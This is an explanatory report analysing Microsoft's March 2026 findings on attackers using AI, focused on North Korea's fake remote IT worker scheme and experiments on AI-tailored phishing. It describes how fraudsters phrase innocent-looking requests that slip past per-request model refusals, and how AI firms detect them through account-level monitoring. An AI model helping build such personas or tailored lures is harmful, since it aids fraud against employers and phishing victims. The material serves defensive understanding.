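# Microsoft's March 2026 report on attackers' use of AI at every stage of a cyberattack

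## What Microsoft published and how to read it

*AI as tradecraft: How threat actors operationalize AI* is a report on how threat actors, the people and groups who carry out or prepare cyberattacks, use artificial intelligence. Microsoft published it on its security blog on 6 March 2026, credited to Microsoft Threat Intelligence, the part of the company that tracks hacking groups. "Tradecraft" means the working methods of spies. Microsoft argues that threat actors now use generative AI (software that produces text, code, images or sound on request) at every stage of an attack, from researching a target to handling the data they steal. Most of this use involves large language models (LLMs), the kind behind ChatGPT and similar assistants.

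The report is a long blog post for people who defend company networks. Unlike a research paper, it has no methods section, and it gives no count of the attacks or groups behind its general statements. It covers the stages of an attack roughly in order, with a few paragraphs or a bulleted list for each, then turns to newer developments and ends with defensive advice, much of it about Microsoft's own products. The report is part of a series in which Microsoft first covered the subject with OpenAI in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and later returned to part of it in *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (October 2026).

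### The stages of an attack

Security analysts divide an attack into stages, together called the attack lifecycle. The usual reference is a catalogue kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The catalogue lists fifteen stages and defines each by the attacker's goal. An invented case shows how the stages fit together.

Suppose a thief wants money from a small shipping company. The thief reads the company's website and its employees' online profiles to find out who pays the bills (reconnaissance), then registers a web address one letter away from a real supplier's and rents a server (resource development). The thief uses that address to send the bookkeeper a message asking them to open an overdue invoice. This is phishing, the use of a deceptive message to get a click, a password or access, and the invoice is the lure. When the bookkeeper opens the file, the thief gains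 access to the computer (initial access) and a hidden program runs (execution). The program restarts whenever the computer does (persistence) and contacts the rented server for instructions (command and control, or C2).

Everything after the break-in counts as post-compromise activity. The thief explores the network (discovery), steals an administrator's password (credential access), uses it to gain wider rights (privilege escalation) and moves to the machine that holds the customer contracts (lateral movement). The thief gathers the contracts (collection), copies them out (exfiltration) and threatens to publish them unless the company pays. Microsoft classes this extortion as "impact", which MITRE defines more narrowly as manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data. The two remaining stages, staying hidden and disabling the victim's defences, tend to run alongside the others.

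A language model could help this thief with most of these steps. It could write the invoice message in fluent Norwegian, find the bug when the hidden program crashes, and sort ten thousand stolen files by how much their owner would pay to keep them private. The thief would still choose the company, send the message and decide how much to demand.

Microsoft's headings closely follow MITRE's list, but execution, credential access, and command and control have no headings of their own in the main text. The report mentions command and control under resource development, and the search for stolen credentials under collection. The claim that AI use spans the lifecycle is fair in the sense that Microsoft can list some use of AI at nearly every stage when all the groups it watches are taken together. That doesn't mean a typical attack involves AI from beginning to end, and readers can't work out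 from the report how many attacks do.

### The central claims

Most malicious use of AI that Microsoft has observed involves producing text, code or media. Threat actors use AI to draft phishing lures, translate, summarize stolen data, write or repair malware, and set up scripts and servers. Microsoft calls AI a "force multiplier" for these tasks, a military term for anything that lets the same number of soldiers do more. The claim is more about speed and volume than novelty. In its passage on post-compromise activity, Microsoft states that AI speeds up existing ways of working and does not introduce fundamentally new behaviour.

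Microsoft also says that "human operators retain control over objectives, targeting, and deployment decisions," and repeats the point in its passage on malware and in its summary near the end. The claim is narrower than it may seem, because a person can control all three and still hand nearly all of the labour to a machine, as a newspaper editor controls a paper without writing the articles.

The remaining claim concerns agentic AI, meaning a model set up to plan steps, use tools, check the results and continue without a human prompt at each step. Microsoft had seen early experiments but no large-scale use, which it attributed mainly to reliability and operational problems. This part of the report has become outdated fastest. By December, *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), published on the same blog, described how AI-assisted attacks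 had accelerated intrusions into Linux servers.

Microsoft says it will organise this material by distinguishing AI used as an accelerator from AI used as a weapon, but it never defines the two terms. An accelerator seems to be AI that helps a person prepare or carry out work that the person then uses, while a weapon seems to be AI that does part of the attacking itself. One rough test is what would happen if the model became unavailable at the moment of the attack. A phishing message that a model wrote last week would still arrive, but AI-enabled malware, Microsoft's term for malware that contains or calls a model while it runs, would lose whatever part depended on the model.

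On this reading, nearly everything in the report counts as acceleration, and only the experiments near its end count as weapons. Some of Microsoft's examples, such as live voice-changing software in job interviews and automated chatbots that handle messages with extortion victims, don't fit neatly into either category. Both run during the deception itself, but neither looks much like an autonomous attack.

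Two Microsoft analysts who had worked on the research were less guarded in conversation. Five days after publication, Greg Schlomer and a colleague introduced as Vlad H. discussed it in *AI as Tradecraft* (2026), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. Asked whether attackers outside research settings were already using malware written by AI from beginning to end, Vlad answered "One hundred percent". The report describes "end-to-end authoring" as still "operator-driven". Both statements can be true if a person directs the work and the model writes every line, but they leave very different impressions. Schlomer thought it was "still pretty early" and expected that, if asked again in six months, he would see a material difference from two years before.

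### The groups Microsoft names

Microsoft names threat actors after weather. Its public naming guide gives each country a surname: Sleet for North Korea, Typhoon for China, Blizzard for Russia and Sandstorm for Iran. An adjective in front distinguishes groups from the same country. Microsoft calls financially motivated criminal groups Tempest, and gives a group it has not yet fully identified the provisional name Storm and a four-digit number. It classes a group that acts for a state as a state group even if the group is after money, as two of the groups in the March report mostly are.

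Other security companies have their own names for the same groups, so a reader following one group through the press will see several names for it. According to ITPro's *Confused at all the threat group names?*, Microsoft and its competitor CrowdStrike have begun to match up the names, with Google and Palo Alto Networks joining in.

The March report names four groups as users of AI:

| Group | Some other names | What Microsoft describes |
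|---|---|---|
| Jasper Sleet | Storm-0287 | False identities for remote IT jobs, and AI help with the daily work once hired |
| Coral Sleet | Storm-1877 | Malware built with AI coding tools; fake company websites and the servers behind them |
| Sapphire Sleet | BlueNoroff, UNC1069 | A single mention, for research behind believable personas |
| Emerald Sleet | Kimsuky, Thallium | Research on publicly known software flaws, which Microsoft observed together with OpenAI |

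All four are North Korean. Part of the explanation is that the researchers, Schlomer and Vlad, both specialise in North Korea, as Schlomer told the podcast. But he also thought that the groups themselves were unusual. Jasper Sleet has probably thousands of operators, working in cells that choose their own tools, so any of them can try a chatbot without asking permission. He contrasted Jasper Sleet with Citrine Sleet and Jade Sleet, more bureaucratic North Korean groups that he thought probably lacked that freedom. Both explanations are plausible, and the published evidence does not settle how much each one matters. The list does not show that North Korea is ahead of China or Russia in this field, or that Chinese and Russian groups were not using AI.

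Microsoft describes criminals using AI to clone executives' voices for payment fraud, help set ransom amounts, and write ransom notes. It does not link any of these uses to a specific group or incident, and the report names no ordinary criminal gang.

Microsoft's follow-up post from the week of the RSAC 2026 security conference, *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), does name a criminal group, Storm-1747. The group was behind Tycoon2FA, a phishing service that customers rented by subscription. But Microsoft presents the service as an example of industrial-scale crime and does not describe any particular use of AI by the group.

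### What Microsoft can and cannot see

Few organisations see as much malicious activity as Microsoft. In its *2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report*, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) says it receives more than 165 trillion security signals a day, which are small records that its products make of events such as logins and file downloads. It screens 5.2 billion emails a day, analyses 31 million warnings about suspicious account use, and works with more than 15,000 security partners.

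These figures describe attacks but don't show whether the attackers used AI. A phishing email reaches Microsoft's filters as finished text, and nothing in it records whether a person or a model wrote it, so analysts have to infer this. In Coral Sleet's code, they pointed to emoji check marks and conversational comments, which AI coding tools often leave behind. These traces are reasonable evidence, but attackers can remove them, and Vlad observed that a simple change of prompt can completely change how a model writes code. Analysts could also mistake the work of a programmer who likes emojis for AI-generated code.

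The company that runs a model can see what people ask of it much better than an outsider can. Microsoft hosts models on its Azure cloud, and its list of alerts includes one for attempts to jailbreak them, which means using prompts to get around their safety rules. For models that other companies run, Microsoft depends on what those companies share, as OpenAI did in the case of Emerald Sleet. When an attacker downloads a model and runs it on a private machine, probably nobody is monitoring its use. Microsoft does not explain how it learned what Jasper Sleet's operators typed into AI services, so an outsider cannot judge how complete its information is.

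For these reasons, "most malicious use" has to mean most of the use that Microsoft noticed. The company also cautions that its examples do not cover every technique it has observed or every threat actor using AI. This problem is not unique to Microsoft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment published a month earlier, says that evidence of attackers adopting AI comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, and that these sources are rarely enough to say with confidence that AI caused a trend. A rise in phishing, for example, could be due to AI or to something unrelated.

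The wording of each claim therefore matters. When Microsoft writes that it "has observed" a named group doing something, it is reporting a finding, even if it does not publish the underlying data. Many of the bulleted lists name nobody, and readers cannot tell how many cases support each item. Other sentences use "could" or "might" and describe possibilities. These kinds of statement often appear together. For example, Microsoft states as fact that Jasper Sleet asked AI services for lists of culturally fitting names, then gives sample prompts of the type that threat actors "might use". The samples are illustrations, and Microsoft does not present them as captured messages. Microsoft also sells many of the security products it recommends at the end, which gives readers some reason to be cautious about its adjectives, though not to doubt its observations.

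### How the press reported it

The most widely repeated phrase was "every stage". On 7 March Lawrence Abrams of the security news site BleepingComputer published *Microsoft: Hackers abusing AI at every stage of cyberattacks*. The headline is a fair but blunter version of Microsoft's own phrase, "along the cyberattack lifecycle". The article quoted the sentence on human control in full, but later said that, according to Microsoft, AI is "used primarily for decision-making rather than for autonomous attacks". This misstates Microsoft's account, in which attackers use AI mainly to produce text, code and media. AI may help them weigh options, but people make the important decisions.

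Fox News's consumer technology column covered the story in *AI now powering cyberattacks, Microsoft warns*, which the blog ABC Tech reposted on 14 April. Fox News wrote "nearly every stage", which is slightly more careful, and told its readers twice that humans remain in control. It also wrote that "Tasks that once took hours or days may now take minutes", but the March report contains no measurements of time. Fox News described the North Korean users as "some of the most advanced cyber groups", whereas Microsoft's analysts had suggested on their podcast that more seasoned groups might be slower to adopt AI.

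Other articles included the limits in the body more often than in the headline. SecureWorld's *AI Is Now a Full-Lifecycle Weapon* used "weapon" in its title, a word Microsoft had tried to keep apart from "accelerator", but explained in the text that human operators keep control of targets and objectives. CyberScoop's *Microsoft warns North Korean threat groups are scaling up fake worker schemes* quoted the limit on agentic AI accurately, but wrongly attributed the whole list of post-compromise uses, from moving through a network to stealing records, to North Korean groups. Microsoft had written that part of the report about threat actors in general and named none.

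## Jasper Sleet: North Korean workers who get remote jobs under false identities

The fullest example in the March report is Jasper Sleet, Microsoft's name for North Korea's programme of remote IT workers. These workers take ordinary jobs at foreign companies under stolen or invented identities, and most of their pay goes to the North Korean state. They don't have to break in, because the employer interviews them and then gives them a laptop and a password. The job offer gets them the access that other attackers get through phishing emails.

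Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet*, a blog post from mid-2025, traces the scheme to at least early 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT appeared. The post also cites a US government finding that more than 300 American companies unknowingly employed such workers between 2020 and 2022. AI therefore can't explain why the scheme works, though it may explain why it has become easier to run.

### One application from start to finish

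A hypothetical programmer in Shenyang, in north-east China, wants a remote job with a software company in Florida. Security companies have seen real cases of each step he takes.

A worker gives a chatbot a dozen job adverts, asks which skills they require, and bases his false identity on the answer. Microsoft saw Jasper Sleet summarise adverts in this way. *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025), by the login software company Okta, reports that the scheme's helpers also signed in to AI recruitment tools meant for employers. It suggests that they could use these tools to post a fake vacancy, collect real applicants' CVs and learn which ones the screening software lets through. Okta could see only the logins, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one.

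Next he needs a name. If he has bought or rented a real person's identity, he uses that person's name. If he is inventing an identity, the chatbot can list names that suit the background he claims and suggest email addresses to match. This helps if he has never met anyone from the country he says he comes from.

AI lets these workers write CVs faster than they could by hand. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* (August 2026), named after the threat intelligence company's term for these workers, describes a customised version of ChatGPT that some of them built for this purpose. It turned any job description into the CV of a senior software engineer with experience at real organisations. OpenAI's case study *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to create extra personas to act as referees for applicants.

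Identity papers are harder, because the face on a stolen driving licence isn't the worker's. Microsoft found Jasper Sleet using an app called Faceswap to put the workers' faces into stolen documents, so that the person on the video call matches the licence. The workers also used AI to turn ordinary photos into polished portraits for their CVs. Some of this work was careless. Microsoft published two CVs, supposedly from different people, that used the same portrait against different backgrounds. IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026) recounts a case from the security company Huntress in which two new employees sent in photos of their Chinese identity cards. The backs of both cards showed the same damage because the two men had photographed the same card.

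At the interview, the worker can use voice-changing software to hide his accent, as Microsoft has seen Jasper Sleet do. The evidence for faked video is more mixed. Okta wrote in April 2025 that interviewers had recorded suspected North Korean applicants using real-time deepfakes, which lay a false face over the speaker's own. Fortune (2025) reported that CrowdStrike thought it "very likely" that the workers used them. But as of mid-2025, Microsoft had not itself seen the workers combine AI voice and video. The March 2026 report lists deepfake video among the methods of threat actors in general, but links only Faceswap and the voice software to Jasper Sleet by name.

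Recorded Future studied the workers' own recordings of their interviews. The applicants appeared on camera while software transcribed the interviewer's questions. They pasted the questions into ChatGPT and read out the answers, often word for word, even when the answers were wrong.

Once he has the job, the company posts a laptop to an American address, where a helper switches it on so that he can control it from Shenyang. He now uses AI to translate messages, draft replies, answer technical questions and write code, much as his colleagues do. He also has to sound like the same person from one week to the next. Most of the AI use probably happens after hiring. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, found that about 80% of these workers' use of Claude was consistent with already having a job. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61% of their activity, and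 interview preparation only 10%.

The worker may well have a second job. Recorded Future watched one operator maintain the email and chat accounts of "Patrick", an employee of an AI company, while interviewing as "Michael Brown" at a physical therapy technology company. When an interview for one persona clashed with a meeting for another, the operators tended to choose the interview, and their managers complained about the absences.

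### What the scheme earns and what it gives access to

The salary goes to a bank or online payment account that the worker or a helper controls, and then through intermediaries to North Korea. The state receives an estimated 85 to 90% of the revenue, according to the FBI's October public warning, *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026).

Estimates of the scheme's income vary widely. US officials put it at nearly $800 million for 2024 alone, CBS News reported. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker Threat*, from the American policy institute CSIS, gives a range of $350 million to $800 million a year. But an FBI estimate cited by Fortune was between hundreds of millions and $1 billion over five years, which is at most $200 million a year on average. These figures are hard to reconcile unless income rose steeply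 or the agencies were counting different things. The scheme probably earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but the public figures don't support a more exact estimate.

Court cases give smaller but firmer numbers. In January 2025, American prosecutors charged two North Koreans and three helpers over a scheme that ran from 2018 to 2024 and involved at least 64 US companies. Ten of those companies paid a total of at least $866,255, or about $87,000 each, which suggests that many of the jobs were short or badly paid. Okta pointed out that short jobs can still be worthwhile if getting the next one takes little effort.

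The helpers, whom investigators call facilitators, are the part of the scheme that American courts can reach. Christina Chapman of Arizona was the first American convicted of helping the workers, according to NBC News' *He was a perfect hire*, and was sentenced to more than eight years in prison. She ran a "laptop farm", where computers from many employers stay switched on so that each employer sees an American internet connection. Okta reports that the Arizona operation allegedly helped place more than 300 workers.

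The FBI warned in October that the workers now spread their laptops over more farms, with fewer machines in each, so that a single raid does less damage. It said they also pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews, and give fingerprints or urine samples for employment checks. They look for people who are short of money, and they have threatened some with violence to keep them involved.

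An employer can lose data as well as the salary it pays, because the worker has a real login, often to source code. The FBI says the workers almost always take data out, because most of them have to record their screens to show their superiors what they did all day. Some later threaten to publish what they took unless they are paid. In another American case, HR Dive reported, helpers set up shell companies with their own websites and bank accounts and received at least $696,000 for their work. The government said the North Korean workers in that scheme had gained access to restricted data from a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

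Microsoft writes that Jasper Sleet uses AI to "get hired, stay hired, and misuse access at scale". The March report gives several examples of the group using AI to get and keep jobs, but no example of misusing access that names the group. The report is therefore much better evidence that AI helps these workers keep their jobs than that it helps them steal from their employers.

### How many workers there are

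Greg Schlomer said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that the workers number in the thousands, and the FBI says the same. At $100,000 a year each, 8,000 workers would bring in $800 million, so Schlomer's estimate is consistent with the highest official one.

By mid-2025, Microsoft had suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts that the workers had created. In March 2026 it said that it had "identified and disrupted thousands of accounts" linked to fraudulent IT work. The second figure may include the first, so comparing them may not show growth. It is also hard to estimate the number of workers from either figure. Recorded Future saw one operator managing at least four identities at once. If that were typical and each identity had one account, 3,000 accounts would belong to about 750 people.

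CrowdStrike's count looks more like a trend. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the company documented 320 incidents in a year, up 220%, which implies about 100 the year before. Some of the rise must be real, but employers had also learned what to look for by then, and CrowdStrike would find more cases if more clients asked it to look.

### Does AI remove the bottleneck?

Schlomer argued that the scheme's growth used to depend on how quickly the workers could create the profiles, CVs and emails needed for each believable persona. He said AI "completely removes that as a bottleneck", so the remaining limit is the number of hours in a day for applying to jobs.

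The applications that Recorded Future tracked fit this account quite well. Between late 2024 and early 2025, one cluster of workers applied to more than 1,100 companies, and some operators sent at least 60 applications a day. Recorded Future thought it highly likely that operators across several clusters had found work at ten or more organisations. Even if all ten jobs came from that one cluster's applications, fewer than one company in a hundred hired anybody. When so few applications succeed, a tool that reduces the time needed to tailor a CV is very useful. The workers also seem to have been short of time, since their interviews clashed with meetings.

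OpenAI's February 2025 case study described people using ChatGPT to write false work histories one at a time. In June, OpenAI's second *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) reported that the core operators were trying to generate CVs automatically from job descriptions and stored persona profiles.

"Completely" is too strong, though, because a CV is only one part of a persona, and AI can't supply a stolen social security number, an American address or a bank account. Personas also don't seem to have been the workers' main shortage. Microsoft noted in mid-2025 that they often reused the same names and profiles, and Recorded Future counted at least 22 personas, few enough that each must have been used to apply to dozens of companies. The workers may have reused personas because good ones were still slow to make, but it seems more likely that the old ones worked well enough.

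AI has not replaced the people in these operations either. In *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*, McKenzie (2026) describes how she talked her way into a North Korean cell's chat channels and followed a new recruit through her first three weeks. The recruit had no technical skills and had never been to a job interview. The cell wanted her as a "caller", somebody who speaks English well enough to attend interviews and client meetings while others do the technical work. Within days she was meeting a client's chief executive. The cell would have had little use for her if voice software and chatbots could do this job reliably.

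The FBI reported in October 2026 that the workers were also hiring more outsiders. They pay freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to sit interviews, do the actual work for a fraction of the salary, and apply by hand for as many jobs as possible, which is the task one would most expect AI to take over. The FBI says paid helpers let the workers evade improved detection and hold more jobs at once. The workers' main constraint therefore seems to have shifted from paperwork to finding people whose faces, voices and addresses an employer will trust. The change still helps them, because they can spend the time paperwork used to take on more applications. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in its October follow-up, counted Jasper Sleet among the North Korean groups that had built AI into their whole workflow, but judged that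 people still directed the operations.

Anthropic thought that a different bottleneck, training, had disappeared. North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, which probably limited how many it could send out. The workers Anthropic studied seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without Claude. The company published simulated versions of their questions, including how to use Outlook and what a colleague's message about a picnic meant. It concluded that the workers were faking technical competence.

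Other sources describe a more capable workforce. Microsoft's 2025 post called the workers "highly skilled" and noted that some employers had counted them among their most talented staff. IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint government warning from July, says that they often have high-level skills. Anthropic may have seen a skewed sample, since people who need help are more likely to ask a chatbot, and good programmers also ask chatbots about tools they don't know. The programme has thousands of operators, so both descriptions can be accurate. Recorded Future found evidence of both in a single group, in which applicants read out wrong answers without noticing and one employee's manager praised his coding but complained that he kept missing meetings.

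AI has probably let North Korea use weaker candidates than before and let stronger ones hold more jobs. Nobody has published figures showing how much each contributed to the scheme's growth. AI was part of the scheme by May 2024, when the FBI listed help with buying access to AI models among the services that American helpers provided.

### Requests that look innocent

Schlomer also said the workers don't need to jailbreak AI models, because they use them as designed. The training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests can block a request for malware, but they have no grounds to block a request for a cover letter.

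He is clearly right about single requests. "Help me respond to this email", one of Microsoft's examples, could come from a fraudster or a nervous new employee, and a model couldn't tell which from the text. A model that refused to write CVs in order to stop North Korean workers would turn away a huge number of honest people for every worker it stopped.

But some of the requests are more revealing. In OpenAI's February case study, people who appeared to have found jobs asked for cover stories to explain why they avoided video calls, worked odd hours or logged in from countries their employers didn't allow. In the June study, people asked how to make a company laptop appear to be in the right country, and requested text for recruiting Americans to receive laptops. An honest employee who had secretly moved abroad might make one or two of these requests, but very few people would have reason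 to make them all.

A company that runs a model can also look at all of an account's requests together. A request for one CV is ordinary, but it is unusual for one account to request CVs for five people with different names and nationalities, then interview answers for each. Recorded Future found that the workers had set up a separate customised version of ChatGPT for each false identity, and had named many of these versions after the identities. This helps a worker keep each identity's story consistent, but it should also make the pattern much easier for OpenAI to spot.

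OpenAI made a similar argument in June 2025. It wrote that the operators had probably built AI into every step to save effort, but that this "also increased their exposure" because OpenAI could see each step and warn others. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also admitted that it couldn't determine the account holders' location or nationality, or whether their applications had succeeded.

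The way Anthropic found the workers' accounts gives Schlomer more support. Anthropic found the first accounts through public reports about the scheme, and more through private exchanges with other companies. It doesn't describe any refusal by the model that exposed the workers. Anthropic banned the accounts and improved its tools for matching activity on its service against this kind of outside evidence.

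Schlomer's argument therefore applies to safeguards that assess each request separately, but much less to companies that monitor accounts and share what they find. It is less clear how much bans hinder the workers. OpenAI had banned dozens of accounts by February 2025, and four months later it reported new ones that behaved similarly. Recorded Future expects the workers to replace lost personas with little effort.

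Employers have evidence that no AI company sees, which is one reason so much official advice concerns checks on applicants and staff. In a healthcare case that Huntress investigated in 2026, three employees who said they were Chinese had connected through services that hide a user's location. That proved little by itself, so the investigators checked when the accounts were in use. Activity peaked at exactly midnight UTC, which is 9 a.m. in Pyongyang.

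## Phishing written with AI, and how much better it works

Many attackers start with a phishing email, and in the March report Microsoft lists four ways AI helps them write one. They use it to translate, so that someone who speaks no Korean can write to a Korean accountant in natural Korean. They use it to imitate companies' internal emails and messages from their suppliers. They give it data scraped from the web, such as a person's job title, employer and recent activity, to tailor the message to that person. They also use it to remove the grammatical mistakes and awkward phrasing that used to give foreign fraudsters away.

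Translation and error removal mainly help attackers who write the victim's language badly. Tailoring could help almost any attacker, because it used to take a person's time for every victim. (Security specialists call tailored phishing "spear phishing".) Microsoft says that lures made with AI are "becoming increasingly effective", but this passage gives no figures and names no group.

### Where the 54% figure comes from

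Microsoft reported in its follow-up post from the RSAC conference that click-through rates, the share of recipients who click the link in an email, were reaching 54% when attackers used AI, compared with roughly 12% for more traditional campaigns.

The post mistakenly calls this "a 450% increase in effectiveness". A click rate that rises from 12% to 54% is 4.5 times as high, which is a 350% increase.

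The words "we are seeing" are a bigger problem, because they suggest that Microsoft measured these rates in real attacks. The post's only footnote, in a passage about which countries attackers target, cites the company's annual report from the previous October. That report, the *Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2025* (Microsoft, 2025), gives the same two figures, also without a footnote. Two sentences later, it says that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, and for that claim it cites an experiment by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. The experiment's main results include click rates of 54% and 12%.

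Microsoft doesn't explicitly say where the figures come from, but it is almost certainly this experiment. Both numbers match, and the same paragraph cites the study and uses its term, "AI-automated". Microsoft would also struggle to produce such a figure from its own data, since its filters can't detect which emails a model wrote. If this is right, "we are seeing" refers to an academic test on 101 people in 2024, not to attacks in 2026.

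Heiding and colleagues recruited their participants through flyers and email lists at universities and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. They told people to expect targeted marketing emails and didn't mention phishing. They then split them at random into four groups of about 25:

- The first group got a spam email from the researchers' own inboxes, which they had toned down until email programs stopped blocking it. 12% clicked.
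- The second got an email by human experts, inviting students from all fields to apply for research jobs. 54% clicked.
- For the third, a program searched the web for each person and wrote a profile, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model turned the profile into an individual email. 54% clicked.
- The fourth got emails from the same program, but a person could correct them first. 56% clicked.

The human experts also got a 54% click rate, without AI and using one email for the whole group. The gap that Microsoft presents as the difference between phishing with and without AI is therefore a gap between a well-aimed email and lightly edited spam. Heiding and colleagues draw a different conclusion, which the study does support, that a model from 2024 performed about as well as skilled people at this task. They also calculate the difference correctly, describing the AI emails as 350% better than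 the spam.

The groups were small: in a group of 25, 12% is three people and 54% is thirteen or fourteen. A standard statistical calculation gives a plausible range of roughly 4% to 30% for the spam and 35% to 71% for the AI emails. The tailored emails clearly did better, but the true ratio could be a good deal lower or higher than 4.5. The participants had also agreed to receive targeted emails, which may have made them more likely to click than a company's bookkeeper would be. On the other hand, only 60 of the 101 either clicked or claimed their gift within a week, so some of the others may never have opened the email. A journal published the study in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) with the same click rates, so the later date doesn't mean the data are newer.

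### What larger experiments found

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, during its regular phishing training. The researchers found public information online about 4,010 of them. For 3,310 of these people, AI models running on the researchers' own computers summarised the information, picked a suitable fictitious sender and wrote an email. For another 100, a senior researcher with experience in phishing did the same job by hand, with five minutes for research and two for writing. The other employees got one of two generic emails, either a password message based on an older training template or a survey invitation written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

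| Share of recipients who clicked | Ordinary phishing | Generic email by AI | Tailored by AI | Written by human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, about 25 people per group | 12% | not tested | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 7,741 people | 4.1% | 3.7% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The two generic emails did about equally well. They used different stories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the writing, but it gives no evidence that AI improves an already competent email. Microsoft's point about grammar and awkward phrasing probably holds for attackers who write badly, but neither experiment included badly written emails.

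Among people with public information online, tailored AI emails got about 1.7 times as many clicks as generic ones. For this comparison, Czybik and colleagues sent generic emails to six groups of about 100 such people. Between 3.3% and 7.6% of each group clicked, and the average was just under 6%. The groups are small, so the estimate is rough, but it is fairer than the overall comparison, in which the tailored emails got about 2.6 times as many clicks. Part of that larger gap comes from who received which email, because the tailored emails could only go to people with public information, while most of the generic emails went to people without any.

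Tailored emails didn't work better when the models had more information about the recipient. Only 6.3% of the people with the most public information clicked on them, about half the rate of the others and barely above the rate for generic emails. The researchers suggest that people with a prominent public profile may be more careful or treat their email differently. That seems at least as likely as the models losing useful details by rewording their material. The researchers noticed that the models reworded more when they had more material, but the share of each profile's words that appeared in the email hardly differed between the groups, at 17% and 18%.

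The experiments produced different results on how AI compares with a skilled person. Heiding and colleagues found no difference, while in Czybik and colleagues' experiment at TU Braunschweig, the human writer got 2.4 times as many clicks as the models. Differences in set-up explain at least some of this. Heiding's team used a leading commercial model, and their human experts wrote one email for everybody. Czybik's team used freely available models, because they assumed a careful attacker would avoid commercial services, and their human writer tailored every message. They expect better models to narrow the gap. Newer models have since overtaken the ones both teams used, so both results probably understate what an attacker could do by December 2026.

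The 10% rate is still a better guide to an ordinary workplace than 54%, because the Braunschweig staff were at work and hadn't signed up to take part. But they had been warned about the training a week before the first emails, which probably made them more careful than usual.

An email's topic can matter far more than whether a person or an AI wrote it. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment at an educational organisation, using phishing emails that seemed to come from inside it. Of the 684 people who received an AI-written email, 12.7% clicked and 5.1% then entered data. Emails written by people did about as well overall. Among the AI-written emails, 40 of 227 people clicked on one about a timely topic, but only 1 of 216 clicked on one with a common phishing theme.

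Czybik and colleagues also summarise two larger studies of generic AI phishing. In a study of 36,699 participants by Weinz and colleagues, click rates passed 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and AI emails outperformed traditional ones in some cases. In a study of 23,743 participants, Sniegowski found that emails from specially trained models often seemed more credible. Across all these experiments, click rates for AI-written emails ranged from under 1% to more than 50%, so no single figure can represent them all. Microsoft chose a figure from the top of that range.

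*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why tailoring works. It surveyed 180 American workers, who judged AI-written phishing emails with increasing detail about their jobs. The first level mentioned only the workplace, and the fourth added a colleague's name and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that people said they would click rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the first level to the fourth. Wrong, vague or out-of-place details had the opposite effect and made people suspicious. The participants knew that every email was fake, so the survey shows which details persuade people but not how many would really click.

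In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI emails based on public social media data more realistic and less suspicious than ordinary phishing samples. Seven of the ten most suspicious AI emails were weakly personalised, compared with only two of the ten least suspicious. Like Microsoft's comparison, the study can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of tailoring, because it compares tailored AI emails with ordinary phishing.

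### What AI does to the cost

The experiments agree much more closely on cost. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research a person and write an email by hand, and their program did the same for about four cents. Czybik and colleagues estimated that an AI-tailored email cost about three cents, compared with seven minutes of an expert's time.

At the Braunschweig click rates, an expert writing to a thousand people would have to work for almost 117 hours and could expect about 240 clicks. The models would cost about $30 and produce about 100 clicks. Very few attackers would choose the expert, even though the expert writes better emails. The choice is different when there is only one target, such as a finance director who can approve large payments. An attacker will be willing to spend seven minutes, or even a week, on that person, and AI saves comparatively little.

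The 50-fold increase in profit that Microsoft quotes is the top of the range that Heiding and colleagues calculated. It also depends on a large audience, and the attacker first has to recover the cost of building the software. The researchers point out that a request for a phishing email can look innocent, as the North Korean workers' requests for CVs can, so refusals by the models are unlikely to add much to that cost.

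In its 2025 report, Microsoft used these same two figures to illustrate an increase in the "scale and efficiency" of phishing, but in the RSAC post it wrote that the higher click rate was "not the result of increased volume" and attributed it to precision. The experiments fit the 2025 interpretation better. People could already write precise emails without AI, but AI lets an attacker send thousands of fairly precise ones for the price of a meal.

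These results apply only to emails that reach the inbox, and real attackers have to get past the spam filter first. Heiding's team edited their spam until email programs accepted it, and the university in Braunschweig set its spam filter to let the test emails through.

### The campaign with AI-written code

*Microsoft details AI-powered defences against novel SVG phishing* (Hipolito, 2025) describes a campaign that Microsoft blocked in August 2025, in which attackers sent SVG files disguised as PDFs. SVG is a text-based image format, and its files can contain working code as well as shapes. The attackers used AI-generated code and made the files look like business dashboards, with the right terminology and an orderly layout. Programmers call this kind of disguise obfuscation. The code still works, but security software has more trouble recognising what it does.

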